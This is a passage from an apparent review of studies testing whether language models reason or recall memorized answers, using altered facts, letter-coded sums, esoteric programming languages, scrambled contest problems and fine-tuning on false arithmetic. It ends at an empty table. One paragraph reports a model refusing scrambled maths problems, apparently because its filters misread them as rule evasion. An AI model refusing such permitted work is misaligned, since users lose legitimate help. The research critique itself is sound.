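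A random error is unlikely to match the ordinary answer exactly, so these errors are better evidence of memory than the drop itself. But they come from three case studies that the researchers chose as illustrations, and nobody has reported how many of the other errors match the ordinary answer.

The ordinary and altered problems are also not matched. The baseline is a set of competition problems from a benchmark called MATH, balanced across five levels of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote only some of these to make the altered set, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest to begin with. Faulty rewriting probably explains little of the drop, since three doctoral students who checked 50 of the new problems judged about 93 percent unambiguous and 95 percent solvable. The researchers did not test the same models on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so the results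 don't show whether that training made the models more prone to such errors.

### A missing procedure or an overridden one?

When a model's wrong answer matches a remembered fact, the model may lack a procedure for the task and be limited to recall, or it may have a sound procedure that the remembered fact overrode. Logic problems are well suited to separating these explanations because researchers can replace the familiar words with meaningless ones.

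Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, asked eleven models whether conclusions followed from premises, and told them to judge only the logic and disregard whether the premises were true. For example, the argument that all birds have four legs, sparrows are birds, and therefore sparrows have four legs is valid although its conclusion is false. Across six datasets, the models averaged 72 percent on problems with believable conclusions and 58 percent on problems with unbelievable conclusions.

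The gap varied widely around that average. It was 27 points on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about sparrows, but only about 4 points on CounterLogic, a benchmark the researchers built. For the other four datasets, the researchers used the models' own judgments to determine which conclusions counted as believable, so those gaps are harder to interpret.

Checking whether errors match memory can't separate recall from faulty reasoning in the syllogism scores. These scores cover only valid arguments, for which the right answer is always yes, so the only possible error is no. A model would also answer no if it judged an unbelievable conclusion by whether it was true, so the error matches memory whatever caused it.

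The researchers replaced words such as "cat" with random strings such as "nsjf" and kept the structure of the argument. All the models they compared did better on these problems than on those with unbelievable conclusions, and better still when the conclusions were believable. Since there are no remembered facts about an "nsjf", the score on the random-string problems is the best measure of reasoning alone. It suggests that the models had some ability to follow the logic, which unbelievable conclusions partly overrode. It also means that believable conclusions made the models look more logical than they were, so the drop from believable to unbelievable problems combines the loss of that help with interference from unbelievable conclusions.

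A second experiment supports this. Joishy and colleagues first asked the model whether the conclusion was true and then, after it replied, whether the conclusion followed from the premises. On syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 99.8 percent, and that of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, rose from 65.9 to 97.5 percent. Answering a question about facts wouldn't teach a model logic, so these models probably already had the procedure. Accuracy did not improve when both questions were in one prompt.

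GPT-4o did not start calling every argument valid, because its accuracy also rose on CounterLogic, where half of the arguments are invalid, from 78.9 to 84.3 percent. A greater readiness to call arguments valid could still explain part of the gain. Results for smaller models were mixed. GPT-4o mini improved only from 42.5 to 54.6 percent on the unbelievable syllogisms, and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 91.7 to 76.1. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini lacks the reasoning procedure or has it but needed more than the extra question to protect it from the unbelievable content.

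Longer arguments did not widen the gap between believable and unbelievable problems, although longer database questions did widen the gap for GPT-5.4-Mini. This may be because the researchers lengthened the arguments by inserting only true statements as intermediate steps, whereas a longer path through an altered database can include more altered facts. The gap depended much more on the argument's form than on its length. It was about 32 points for arguments of the form "*p* or *q*; not *p*; therefore *q*", but minimal for "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*".

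Reasoning models had little trouble with the syllogisms. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7 percent whether the conclusions were believable or not, and a DeepSeek model scored 98.6 percent with believable conclusions and 97.6 percent with unbelievable ones. But on some of the other datasets, both models did worse when the conclusion was unbelievable.

### Games with altered payoffs

Researchers can change the payoffs in strategic games so that the well-known best strategies become wrong. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) does this with two games that models played over many rounds.

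In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Let *R* be each player's payoff if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so in a single round a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The researchers substituted the payoffs of another game, the Stag Hunt, where *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*, so a player now gets more by cooperating if the other player cooperates.

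Many models responded by cooperating more, so they were not just repeating a remembered rule to defect. The Claude 4 models and DeepSeek R1 remained more cautious. Defecting, the remembered strategy, isn't clearly an error here, because it is the safer choice in a Stag Hunt and the best reply to a player who defects.

The altered version of rock-paper-scissors is a better test. In the usual game, the strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play each option a third of the time. The researchers made results between rock and paper count triple. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. An opponent's average payoff is then *s* − 3*p* from rock, 3*r* − *s* from paper and *p* − *r* from scissors. An opponent has nothing to exploit only if all three are zero, which gives *r* = *p* and *s* = 3*p*. The player should therefore choose rock a fifth of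 the time, paper a fifth and scissors three fifths. A player who still chose each option a third of the time would lose an average of two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always played paper.

Georgousis and colleagues found that many models still chose each of the three moves about equally often, though stronger models adapted better. A model that remembered the usual strategy would choose the moves equally often, but so might a model that was guessing. The result would have been easier to interpret if the remembered strategy had differed from a guess.

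### Is it reasonable to doubt a false premise?

A model that keeps its remembered answer isn't always making a mistake. If a document gives the wrong capital for France, a careful reader may suspect a misprint. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models adopted the supplied answer in most cases on all but one of its datasets. GPT and Claude kept the remembered answer most often, and every model was more likely to keep it when it pointed out the conflict with the supplied answer in its explanation to the user. This correlation would be expected if models sometimes reject a supplied fact because they doubt it, but it doesn't prove that they do.

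In the logic experiment, considering whether the conclusion was true had the opposite effect and helped most models follow the premises. The instructions probably explain the difference. Joishy and colleagues asked what followed from the premises and told the models to set factual truth aside, so a premise that seemed false was no reason to answer "no".

Results also depend on how convincing the false information is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. When one study replaced names in existing passages, models kept the remembered answer 47 percent of the time. When the other supplied fluent false evidence, models followed it 96 percent of the time. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on attention heads, components inside the network that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads promote the answer in the prompt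 and others promote the remembered answer, but they can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. The size of a drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on how the researchers wrote the false facts, so it is not a general measure of how much a model relies on recall.

Some altered problems can reasonably be read as mistakes. An example in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* defines average speed as time divided by distance and gives 1/60 km/h as the correct answer for a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The number follows from the new formula, but the unit should be hours per kilometer. The model answered 60 km/h. It may have ignored the formula or treated it as a mistake.

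When a question is openly hypothetical, doubt about the premise is a weak explanation for a model's failure to follow it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers used another model to grade the explanations. Among responses that scored below 60 out of 100, the share that strayed from the premise ranged from 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 38.8 percent for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

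The database results for GPT-5.4-Mini also don't fit well with the idea that the model rejected the altered facts. If it had, it should have made some errors at Level 1, where it only had to read a single row, but it answered all 61 of those questions correctly. Its errors began when it had to combine facts. This fits better with the model using remembered facts in intermediate steps, or with it having trouble following links that it could bypass in the original database by recalling the answers.

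## Changing the notation or wording of a problem

Researchers can also keep the rule, the facts and the answer the same and change only how a problem looks, for instance by writing a sum in letters instead of digits. A model with a general procedure should still solve the problem if it can read the new form. But reading the new form is an extra step where the model can make mistakes, so a lower score could mean either that the model has no general procedure or that the new version is harder.

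### Addition with letters for digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, asked models to add two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, then replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols. In the version they print, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 27 + 62 = 89 becomes ay + ea = rc. The prompt lists the sum of every pair of letters, such as y + a = c, explains how to add in columns and carry, and works through two examples, all without mentioning digits. The model can look up each sum in the list instead of having to remember it.

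Here are the scores of seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |

Yan and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in accuracy to 7.5 percent or less, but several models scored higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the sums right. Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns rather than by following a rule.

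The scores make performance look worse than it was, because errors in single columns add up on long sums, as they did in other bases. A model that used the table correctly for 84 percent of columns would get only about 7 percent of 15-digit sums right. But scoring 99.8 percent on sums of that length requires getting about 99.99 percent of columns right, so the letters made each step much less reliable.

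Practice at working through long problems seems to help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. It did slightly worse than the original with digits but scored 27.2 percent with letters, compared with the original's 4.0 percent. The added training probably included little arithmetic with letters, so the original's low score was probably due in part to difficulty carrying out a long series of steps.

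Yan and colleagues also tried a code in which digits stood for other digits, such as 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. On numbers of one to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4 percent with letters but 1.3 percent with the swapped digits. Both codes are arbitrary, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. The model's knowledge of ordinary sums probably interfered, much as familiar facts interfered with logic problems that models could solve when random strings replaced the words.

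### Stating the rules, swapping the numbers and further training

The same study reports that models add worse when the prompt states the rules of addition, based on tests of six small models adding ordinary digits. The prompt gave them the column method and worked examples, and another model judged whether they carried correctly. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74.5 percent to between 38.3 and 55.1 percent, depending on the version of the prompt. Two of the Llama models did slightly better with one version. Qwen2.5-7B's score hardly changed when the prompt only asked it to explain addition before adding.

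Yan and colleagues take the drop as further evidence of pattern matching, but a model that already adds well gains nothing from being told how, and a prescribed layout may disrupt a method that works. The result is more useful as a control for the letter test, where the prompt also prescribes the column method and gives examples. With such a prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying was at least 38.3 percent in digits and 0.1 percent in letters. The prompt's layout can therefore explain part of the drop in the letter test, but the letters seem to account for much of it.

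Another check was whether a model that gets *A* + *B* right also gets *B* + *A* right. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5-7B got one order right and the other wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15 percent. Its overall accuracy was 83 percent, so independent errors would make it get the first order right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14 percent of pairs, and the reverse just as often. It therefore failed no more often than its ordinary mistakes would predict. Llama 3.3 70B provides better evidence that order matters, since it failed this check consistently over ten attempts on 1,771 pairs. Random errors can't explain that, so its method must depend on the order of the numbers.

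Further training on sums in digits raised Qwen2.5-7B's score in digits from 83.0 to 97.2 percent, but its score in letters fell from 0.6 percent to zero. After training on letters, it scored 96.9 percent on sums of one to three letters, 69.4 percent on four to six, and only 1.2 percent on ten to twelve, and it could no longer answer in digits. The model improved only in the notation it had practiced, as one would expect if it had learned a narrow procedure.

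### Rare programming languages

Researchers can also ask for programs in unfamiliar notation. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked five models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Four move along a row of memory cells or change a cell by one, and the other four handle input, output and loops. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

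The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the esoteric languages, solving nine problems (11.2 percent) in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the output. No model solved a problem outside the 20 easiest in any of the five esoteric languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

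Sharma and Chopra argue that the gap arises mainly because these languages rarely appear in training text. They couldn't inspect that text, so they instead counted the public GitHub projects tagged with each language. The table gives these counts and GPT-5.4's scores in percent, including those from a later study that gave the model tools.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score from prompting | Score with tools |
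|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 |

Python has 684,596 such projects, so all five languages are rare. But their inventors also designed them to be hard to write in. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this when they describe the benchmark, and they call the exotic syntax a more important cause than rarity.

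In their appendix on this objection, they argue that difficulty alone wouldn't push scores so low, since AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and discovered new algorithms. But those achievements show only that AI can solve hard problems, and the models solved all of these problems in Python. The objection is about how hard it is to express the solutions in Brainfuck, which those achievements don't measure. They also mention Rust, a less common language in which models do well. Rust is meant for writing real software, though, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as in rarity. They concede that proving their explanation would require an invented language, with equally complex syntax, that models had seen to different degrees in training.

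Rarity doesn't predict the scores within the benchmark either. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra also use rarity to explain why the kinds of errors differ between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which they class as better covered, many programs ran but gave wrong output. In the other three, most programs were too malformed to run. But by their own count, Whitespace is better covered than Befunge-98. The Whitespace failures have a more specific cause than rarity. The models kept writing visible characters, and a single one makes a program invalid.

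### The same model with tools

Later results further weaken the case for rarity. The EsoLang-Bench project page gives 13.8 percent as the best Brainfuck score for an agent, a model that can use tools such as an interpreter to run its programs. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7 percent over four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Weaker agents still struggled, with Kimi K2.5 averaging 11.3 percent.

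GPT-5.4 scored zero in Whitespace without these tools. The tools don't change how much Whitespace the model saw in training, so the language's rarity alone can't explain the zero.

In Brainfuck, the two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it by hand. One of the easiest problems was adding two integers, which takes one short line of Python. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. Using a generator is easier because a person or model writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what each memory cell holds and where the program is on the tape, while a Python program can name the cells and reuse working parts.

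When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban didn't change how rare Brainfuck is, so most of the drop must come from the difficulty of writing it by hand. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than the five it had solved with at most five rounds of feedback. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, as Sharma and colleagues note, because the agents could solve those problems without a generator.

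The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Written advice to build a generator left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 solved Brainfuck problems, but a small library of ready-made parts, which contained no solutions, raised its score to 64. Sonnet evidently had enough knowledge to solve most of the problems once it had the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven problems even with the library.

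Rarity does seem to matter in languages designed for everyday use. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on Gleam and MoonBit, which have very little public code. The vast majority of failures were syntax errors, which suggests that the models hadn't learned the grammar. As with a failed comprehension check, these failures don't show whether the models could have worked out the algorithm.

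### An equally hard version in familiar notation

To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers need a control that is as hard and as long as the altered problem but uses familiar notation. For Brainfuck, they could ask for a Python program that uses only eight functions, each equivalent to one Brainfuck command. The model would have to track the same memory cells and write about as many steps. If it did much better than in Brainfuck, the unfamiliar notation would be an obstacle, but if it did just as badly, the notation would not be the cause. None of these studies of esoteric languages includes such a control.

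For addition in letters, the matching control is a prompt in digits with the same table of sums, instructions and examples. The prompts that state the rules in digits come close but lack the table. A good control would also match how the text breaks into tokens. A model may receive a string such as "dcce" in chunks of several letters, so it has to separate the letters before it can add in columns, and the chunks may not line up as groups of digits do.

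Python with 1-based indexing largely avoids this problem because it is about as easy to write as ordinary Python. Researchers who control the training data can directly change how rare a notation is, for example by filtering a programming language out of the pretraining text.

### Scrambled contest problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. They used 13 transformations, such as reversing the letters of every word, alternating the words of two problems, and writing the text back and forth across a grid. When a transformation needed decoding, they explained in the prompt how to undo it and asked the model to recover the problem before solving it.

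Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make Claude look as bad at mathematics as Nemotron-7B, even though the two models failed for different reasons.

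The scores depend on both decoding the text and doing the mathematics, and at least some of the failures come from decoding. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65 percent of the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Some models also ran out of tokens. Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 of its roughly 32,000 allowed tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle, and it solved none of them.

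Golikov and colleagues tried to remove decoding as a factor by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. Extra work earlier in a response can therefore lower accuracy even when nothing is scrambled, and decoding adds such work. A suitable control would have the model copy out an unscrambled version of the problem, at similar length, before solving it.

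This benchmark also cannot rule out recall, because a model that decodes the text has the original contest problem, whose answer is public. GPT-5.4's small drop is compatible with either solving these problems or remembering some of them. Changing the numbers in a problem is a better test for recall, because the memorized answer is then wrong.

### One family puzzle with different numbers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in a short puzzle. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of small numbers and tested each model on each version at least 30 times.

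GPT-4 averaged 48 percent, but it got one version right almost every time and another almost never. Occasional slips in a general procedure wouldn't produce this pattern, since adding 1 is about equally easy for any small number. GPT-4 may have been recalling similar puzzles or using a shortcut that happened to work for some numbers, and the scores don't show which.

The study has a better control than most. The researchers kept the first sentence and the numbers but asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which also has the answer *M* + 1. Models did well on these questions, and most of the variation between versions disappeared, so their errors on the puzzle did not come from misreading the numbers or failing to add 1. But the control questions are easier than the puzzle, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so an equally hard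 question would have been a stricter control.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the researchers published the puzzle, solved all four versions almost perfectly but did badly on a closely related puzzle that featured both Alice and her brother Bob. To see whether contamination could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it remained poor at the related puzzle. Contamination is therefore a plausible explanation for Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on the puzzle.

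Reasoning models did better on average, but the accuracy of many still varied with the numbers used. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent on a version about friends instead of siblings. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73 percent on AIME 2024 but 0.3 percent on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70 percent over three of the puzzles. These models are now old, and the authors acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of puzzles.

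### When the altered question is faulty

Some changes in wording make a question harder or alter what it means. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 10 to 93 percent across 16 models, with smaller drops for models trained to reason. The researchers intended the change to block recall, but a model that has memorized the original answer can choose "None" because that answer is missing. The change also makes the question harder for a model that hasn't memorized the answer, because it has to rule out every other option instead of recognizing one correct answer.

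The researchers made the same change to public questions and to private ones that models are unlikely to have seen. This comparison partly controls for the added difficulty, because both sets became harder in the same way. Accuracy fell more on the public questions, which suggests that contamination had raised some of the original scores.

The best-known reworded problems come from GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which Apple researchers altered grade-school word problems. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that changing the names and numbers did little harm to strong models. Adding a statement that was meant to be irrelevant did much more harm, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. The Apple researchers concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

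Apple did not release these questions, so a rerun in March 2026 used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added distracting statements to the problems, which produced 945 usable questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell about as far as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added statement was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the 945. One rejected statement would lead a careful reader to change a basketball player's total, because it said that three of the player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. An approved statement offered a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order.

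On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. Newer models can't explain why the reported failure almost disappeared, because the rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its study.

The rerun used only 117 questions, so it could have missed a loss of a few points, but not a loss of 30 points. The check may also have removed some distractors that were irrelevant but tempting. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking, it approved 36 percent of the questions, three times as many as GPT-5.5 had, and the loss was still indistinguishable from zero.

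## Fine-tuning a model on false arithmetic

Researchers who rewrite a question can rarely be sure that the training text contained nothing like it. In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the answers instead. Their method, Misleading Fine-Tuning, trains a model on expressions that follow a false rule, such as 4 + 6 = 12. They then gave the models word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has if he starts with 4 and buys 6 more. The fine-tuning data contained no word problems, so a model that answers 12 has applied the false rule to a new kind of question.

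### Why change the answers?

The probability that a question *x* appears in pretraining text with an answer *y* is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

Some researchers change the question to make P(*x*) small, but any sensible question has some chance of occurring. Changing the answer makes P(*y* | *x*) small, so the pair is rare even if the question is common. For example, people often write 4 + 6 but almost always follow it with 10. A model that consistently gives the intended kind of false answer must therefore have learned to do so in fine-tuning.

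This argument applies to the whole pattern of answers rather than to each one. For instance, 4 + 6 = 12 is correct in base 8, but the same rule gives 1 + 1 = 4, which is wrong in every base.

Chen and colleagues describe reasoning as two steps. The model first turns a question into an expression, such as 4 + 6, and then evaluates it. A model that doesn't reason would go straight from the wording of the question to an answer. Fine-tuning on false expressions changes the second step, so the model's answers to word problems should also change if it uses that step to solve them, and stay the same if it solves them some other way.

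### Relabelled digits and redefined operations

One kind of false rule relabels the digits. Each digit from 1 to 8 becomes the next one, 9 becomes 1, and 0 stays the same, so 22 × 3 = 66 becomes 33 × 4 = 77. The model should answer 42 + 14 with 235, because 42 and 14 stand for 31 and 93, and their sum, 124, is relabeled as 235. These statements are ordinary arithmetic written with relabeled digits, much like the sums with swapped digits that Yan and colleagues put in a prompt.

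The other kind redefines an operation. If *a* plus *b* now means *a* + *b* + *k*, then 4 plus 6 is 12 when *k* = 2. Subtraction has to change as well, because taking 6 away from 12 should lead back to 4. To find the new rule, one first needs the number that plays the part of zero. This is −*k*, since *a* + (−*k*) + *k* = *a*. The opposite of *b* is then whatever combines with *b* to give −*k*, which is −*b* − 2*k*. Subtracting *b* means adding its opposite:

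*a* + (−*b* − 2*k*) + *k* = *a* − *b* − *k*.

With *k* = 2, this gives 12 − 6 − 2 = 4, as required. Similarly, if multiplication becomes *a* × *b* × *k*, division becomes *a* / *b* / *k*. With *k* = 2, 3 times 4 is 24, and 24 divided by 4 is 3.

The new operations don't quite form a field, a system in which addition and multiplication fit together as they do in ordinary arithmetic, although Chen and colleagues wanted them to. For example, 3 × (1 plus 1) is 3 × 4 = 12 when *k* = 2, but multiplying out the bracket first gives 3 plus 3, which is 8. This matters little here because each test problem used a single operation.

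### How well the false rules carried over

The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each training set had 3,600 examples, some in symbols and some in words, such as "42 plus 14". The word problems came from 40 templates for each operation. For the redefined operations, they averaged results over three values of *k* (3, 5 and 7 for addition and subtraction).

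They also trained the models to reply with only the answer. A model that wrote out "4 + 6 =" while solving a word problem would have turned the problem into an expression like those in its training, and could then have completed that expression without any transfer.

Here are the scores, in percent, counting an answer as correct if it follows the false rule.

| Model | Relabelled digits: expressions | Relabelled digits: word problems | New addition and subtraction: expressions | New addition and subtraction: word problems |
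|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.1 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 86.5 |
| Phi-3-4B | 89.6 | 80.4 | 88.8 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6 | 73.1 | 99.3 | 92.1 |

With relabelled digits, the models got about 90 percent or more of the expressions right, and all but the smallest model got over 80 percent of the word problems right. A model is very unlikely to reach an answer such as 235 by accident, so the false rules carried over.

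Most models still did worse on word problems than on expressions. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the models also rely partly on memorization. But the gap could also arise if models misread the story or go back to ordinary arithmetic. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were correct in ordinary arithmetic, or how well the models solved the same word problems before the misleading training.

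The word problems are also very simple. Each has two numbers and one operation, and phrases such as "buys 6 more" make the operation obvious. Turning a longer story into an expression is much harder. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on grade-school problems of two to eight steps, with the numbers replaced by letters and a formula as the answer. Llama-3 8B got 45.7 percent right without writing out steps.

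### Harder rules and smaller models

Chen and colleagues also tried rules that change the calculation more, using two Llama models and 7,200 training examples for each rule. Under the first rule below, a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 ends up with 4² + 6 = 22. Scores are again in percent.

| New rule | 8B: expressions | 8B: word problems | 3B: expressions | 3B: word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
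| *a* plus *b* = *a*² + *b* | 93.8 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 16.6 |
| *a* plus *b* = *a*² + *ab* | 90.6 | 72.1 | 32.8 | 13.6 |
| *a* times *b* = *ab* + 5 | 99.6 | 89.5 | 94.5 | 65.7 |
| *a* times *b* = *ab*² | 91.2 | 80.7 | 55.9 | 21.4 |

The larger model did better throughout, and its scores fell less from expressions to word problems. For the first rule, the drop was 20 points for the larger model and 62 for the smaller one. The first version of the paper suggests on this basis that reasoning may emerge suddenly as models grow, but two sizes aren't enough to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The smaller model also failed to learn some of the rules. It got only a third of the expressions right for *a*² + *ab*, so its low score on word problems is weak evidence of poor transfer.

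Model size predicts scores poorly across model families. On word problems with the simpler addition and subtraction rules, Llama-3.2-3B scored higher than Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have more than twice as many weights.

### Pictures and logic

The researchers next tested two models that accept images. The models first practiced answering arithmetic problems in pictures, then learned the false rules from text alone. Qwen2-VL-7B then got 91.5 percent of the picture problems right under the false rules, compared with 96.0 percent under ordinary rules before the false training. LLaVa-NeXT-8B got 57.8 percent, down from 72.6. LLaVa already had trouble with the pictures before the false training, so the false rules don't account for all of its errors. The pictures contained arithmetic problems rather than stories, however, so a model may only have had to read the text in them to recover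 the kind of question it had practiced.

A test with logic is harder to interpret. In a set of logical formulas, Chen and colleagues swapped "all" with "some" and "and" with "or", but kept the original verdict on whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown. After training on these formulas, Llama-3.1-8B got 68.8 percent right on ordinary sentences with the same swaps. It had scored 66.2 percent under standard logic. But a model whose answers didn't depend on the swapped words would also give the original verdicts. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how often a model trained only on standard logic gives those verdicts for the altered sentences. They give two examples in which it doesn't, but no overall score.

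### Finding the true sum and then translating it

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a human-like way instead of reciting answers to similar problems. The transfer is good evidence that the models solve expressions and word problems partly by the same process, but that shared process need not include a method of adding. A model could retrieve 4 + 6 = 10 from memory and then add 2. The false answer, 12, would be new, but the model would have recalled the true sum instead of computing it.

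Chen and colleagues consider a version of this objection for relabelled digits. A model might decode the numbers in a story, solve the problem as usual and encode the answer. They think it optimistic to expect a model to learn both translations by itself, and they offer the redefined operations as a better test. With these, the model has to recognize the operation, because it must add *k* to a sum but subtract it from a difference. This shows that the model does more than apply one fixed code to every number, but not how it finds the sum or difference before correcting it.

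*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) gives direct evidence that models can work this way when the false rule is in the prompt. The researchers showed models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the false answer 86 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the true sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Evidently, the model first computes the true sum, and the original six heads then add 1.

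Ye and colleagues found that the same heads are involved in base-8 addition, where Gemma often seems to add in base 10 and then try to adjust the digits. For example, 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8 but 48 in base 10. In 100 problems of this type, the model left the base-10 answer unchanged 68 times and corrected both digits only 16 times. With the six heads disabled, it gave the base-10 answer every time.

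Fine-tuning may not work like prompting, and Chen and colleagues got very different results from the two. When they put 12 examples of a false rule in a prompt, two Llama models scored zero on both expressions and word problems. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a Llama model of similar size was nearly perfect after eight examples, so the zeros probably reflect the choice of prompt or rule more than what such models can learn from examples.

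Results on the harder rules are some evidence against the simplest form of translation. Both 4 + 6 and 3 + 7 equal 10, but under the rule *a*² + *b* they become 22 and 16, so a model needs the first number as well as the true sum to get these answers. The 8B model still got 73.8 percent of the word problems under this rule right. However, both models did best on *ab* + 5, the only one of the four harder rules that requires only the ordinary answer and a constant. That result would be expected if the models were translating, but *ab* + 5 may also be the easiest of the four to calculate.

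If the model translates the true sum into a false one, it could still have either looked up the true sum or computed it. The counting argument makes lookup implausible for long numbers, but the transfer doesn't strengthen that argument.

### Which layers have to change?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the 32 layers of Phi-3-4B and froze the rest to find out where the shared step takes place. They used the simpler redefined operations. Text passes through the layers in order. These are the scores in percent.

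| Layers trained | Expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
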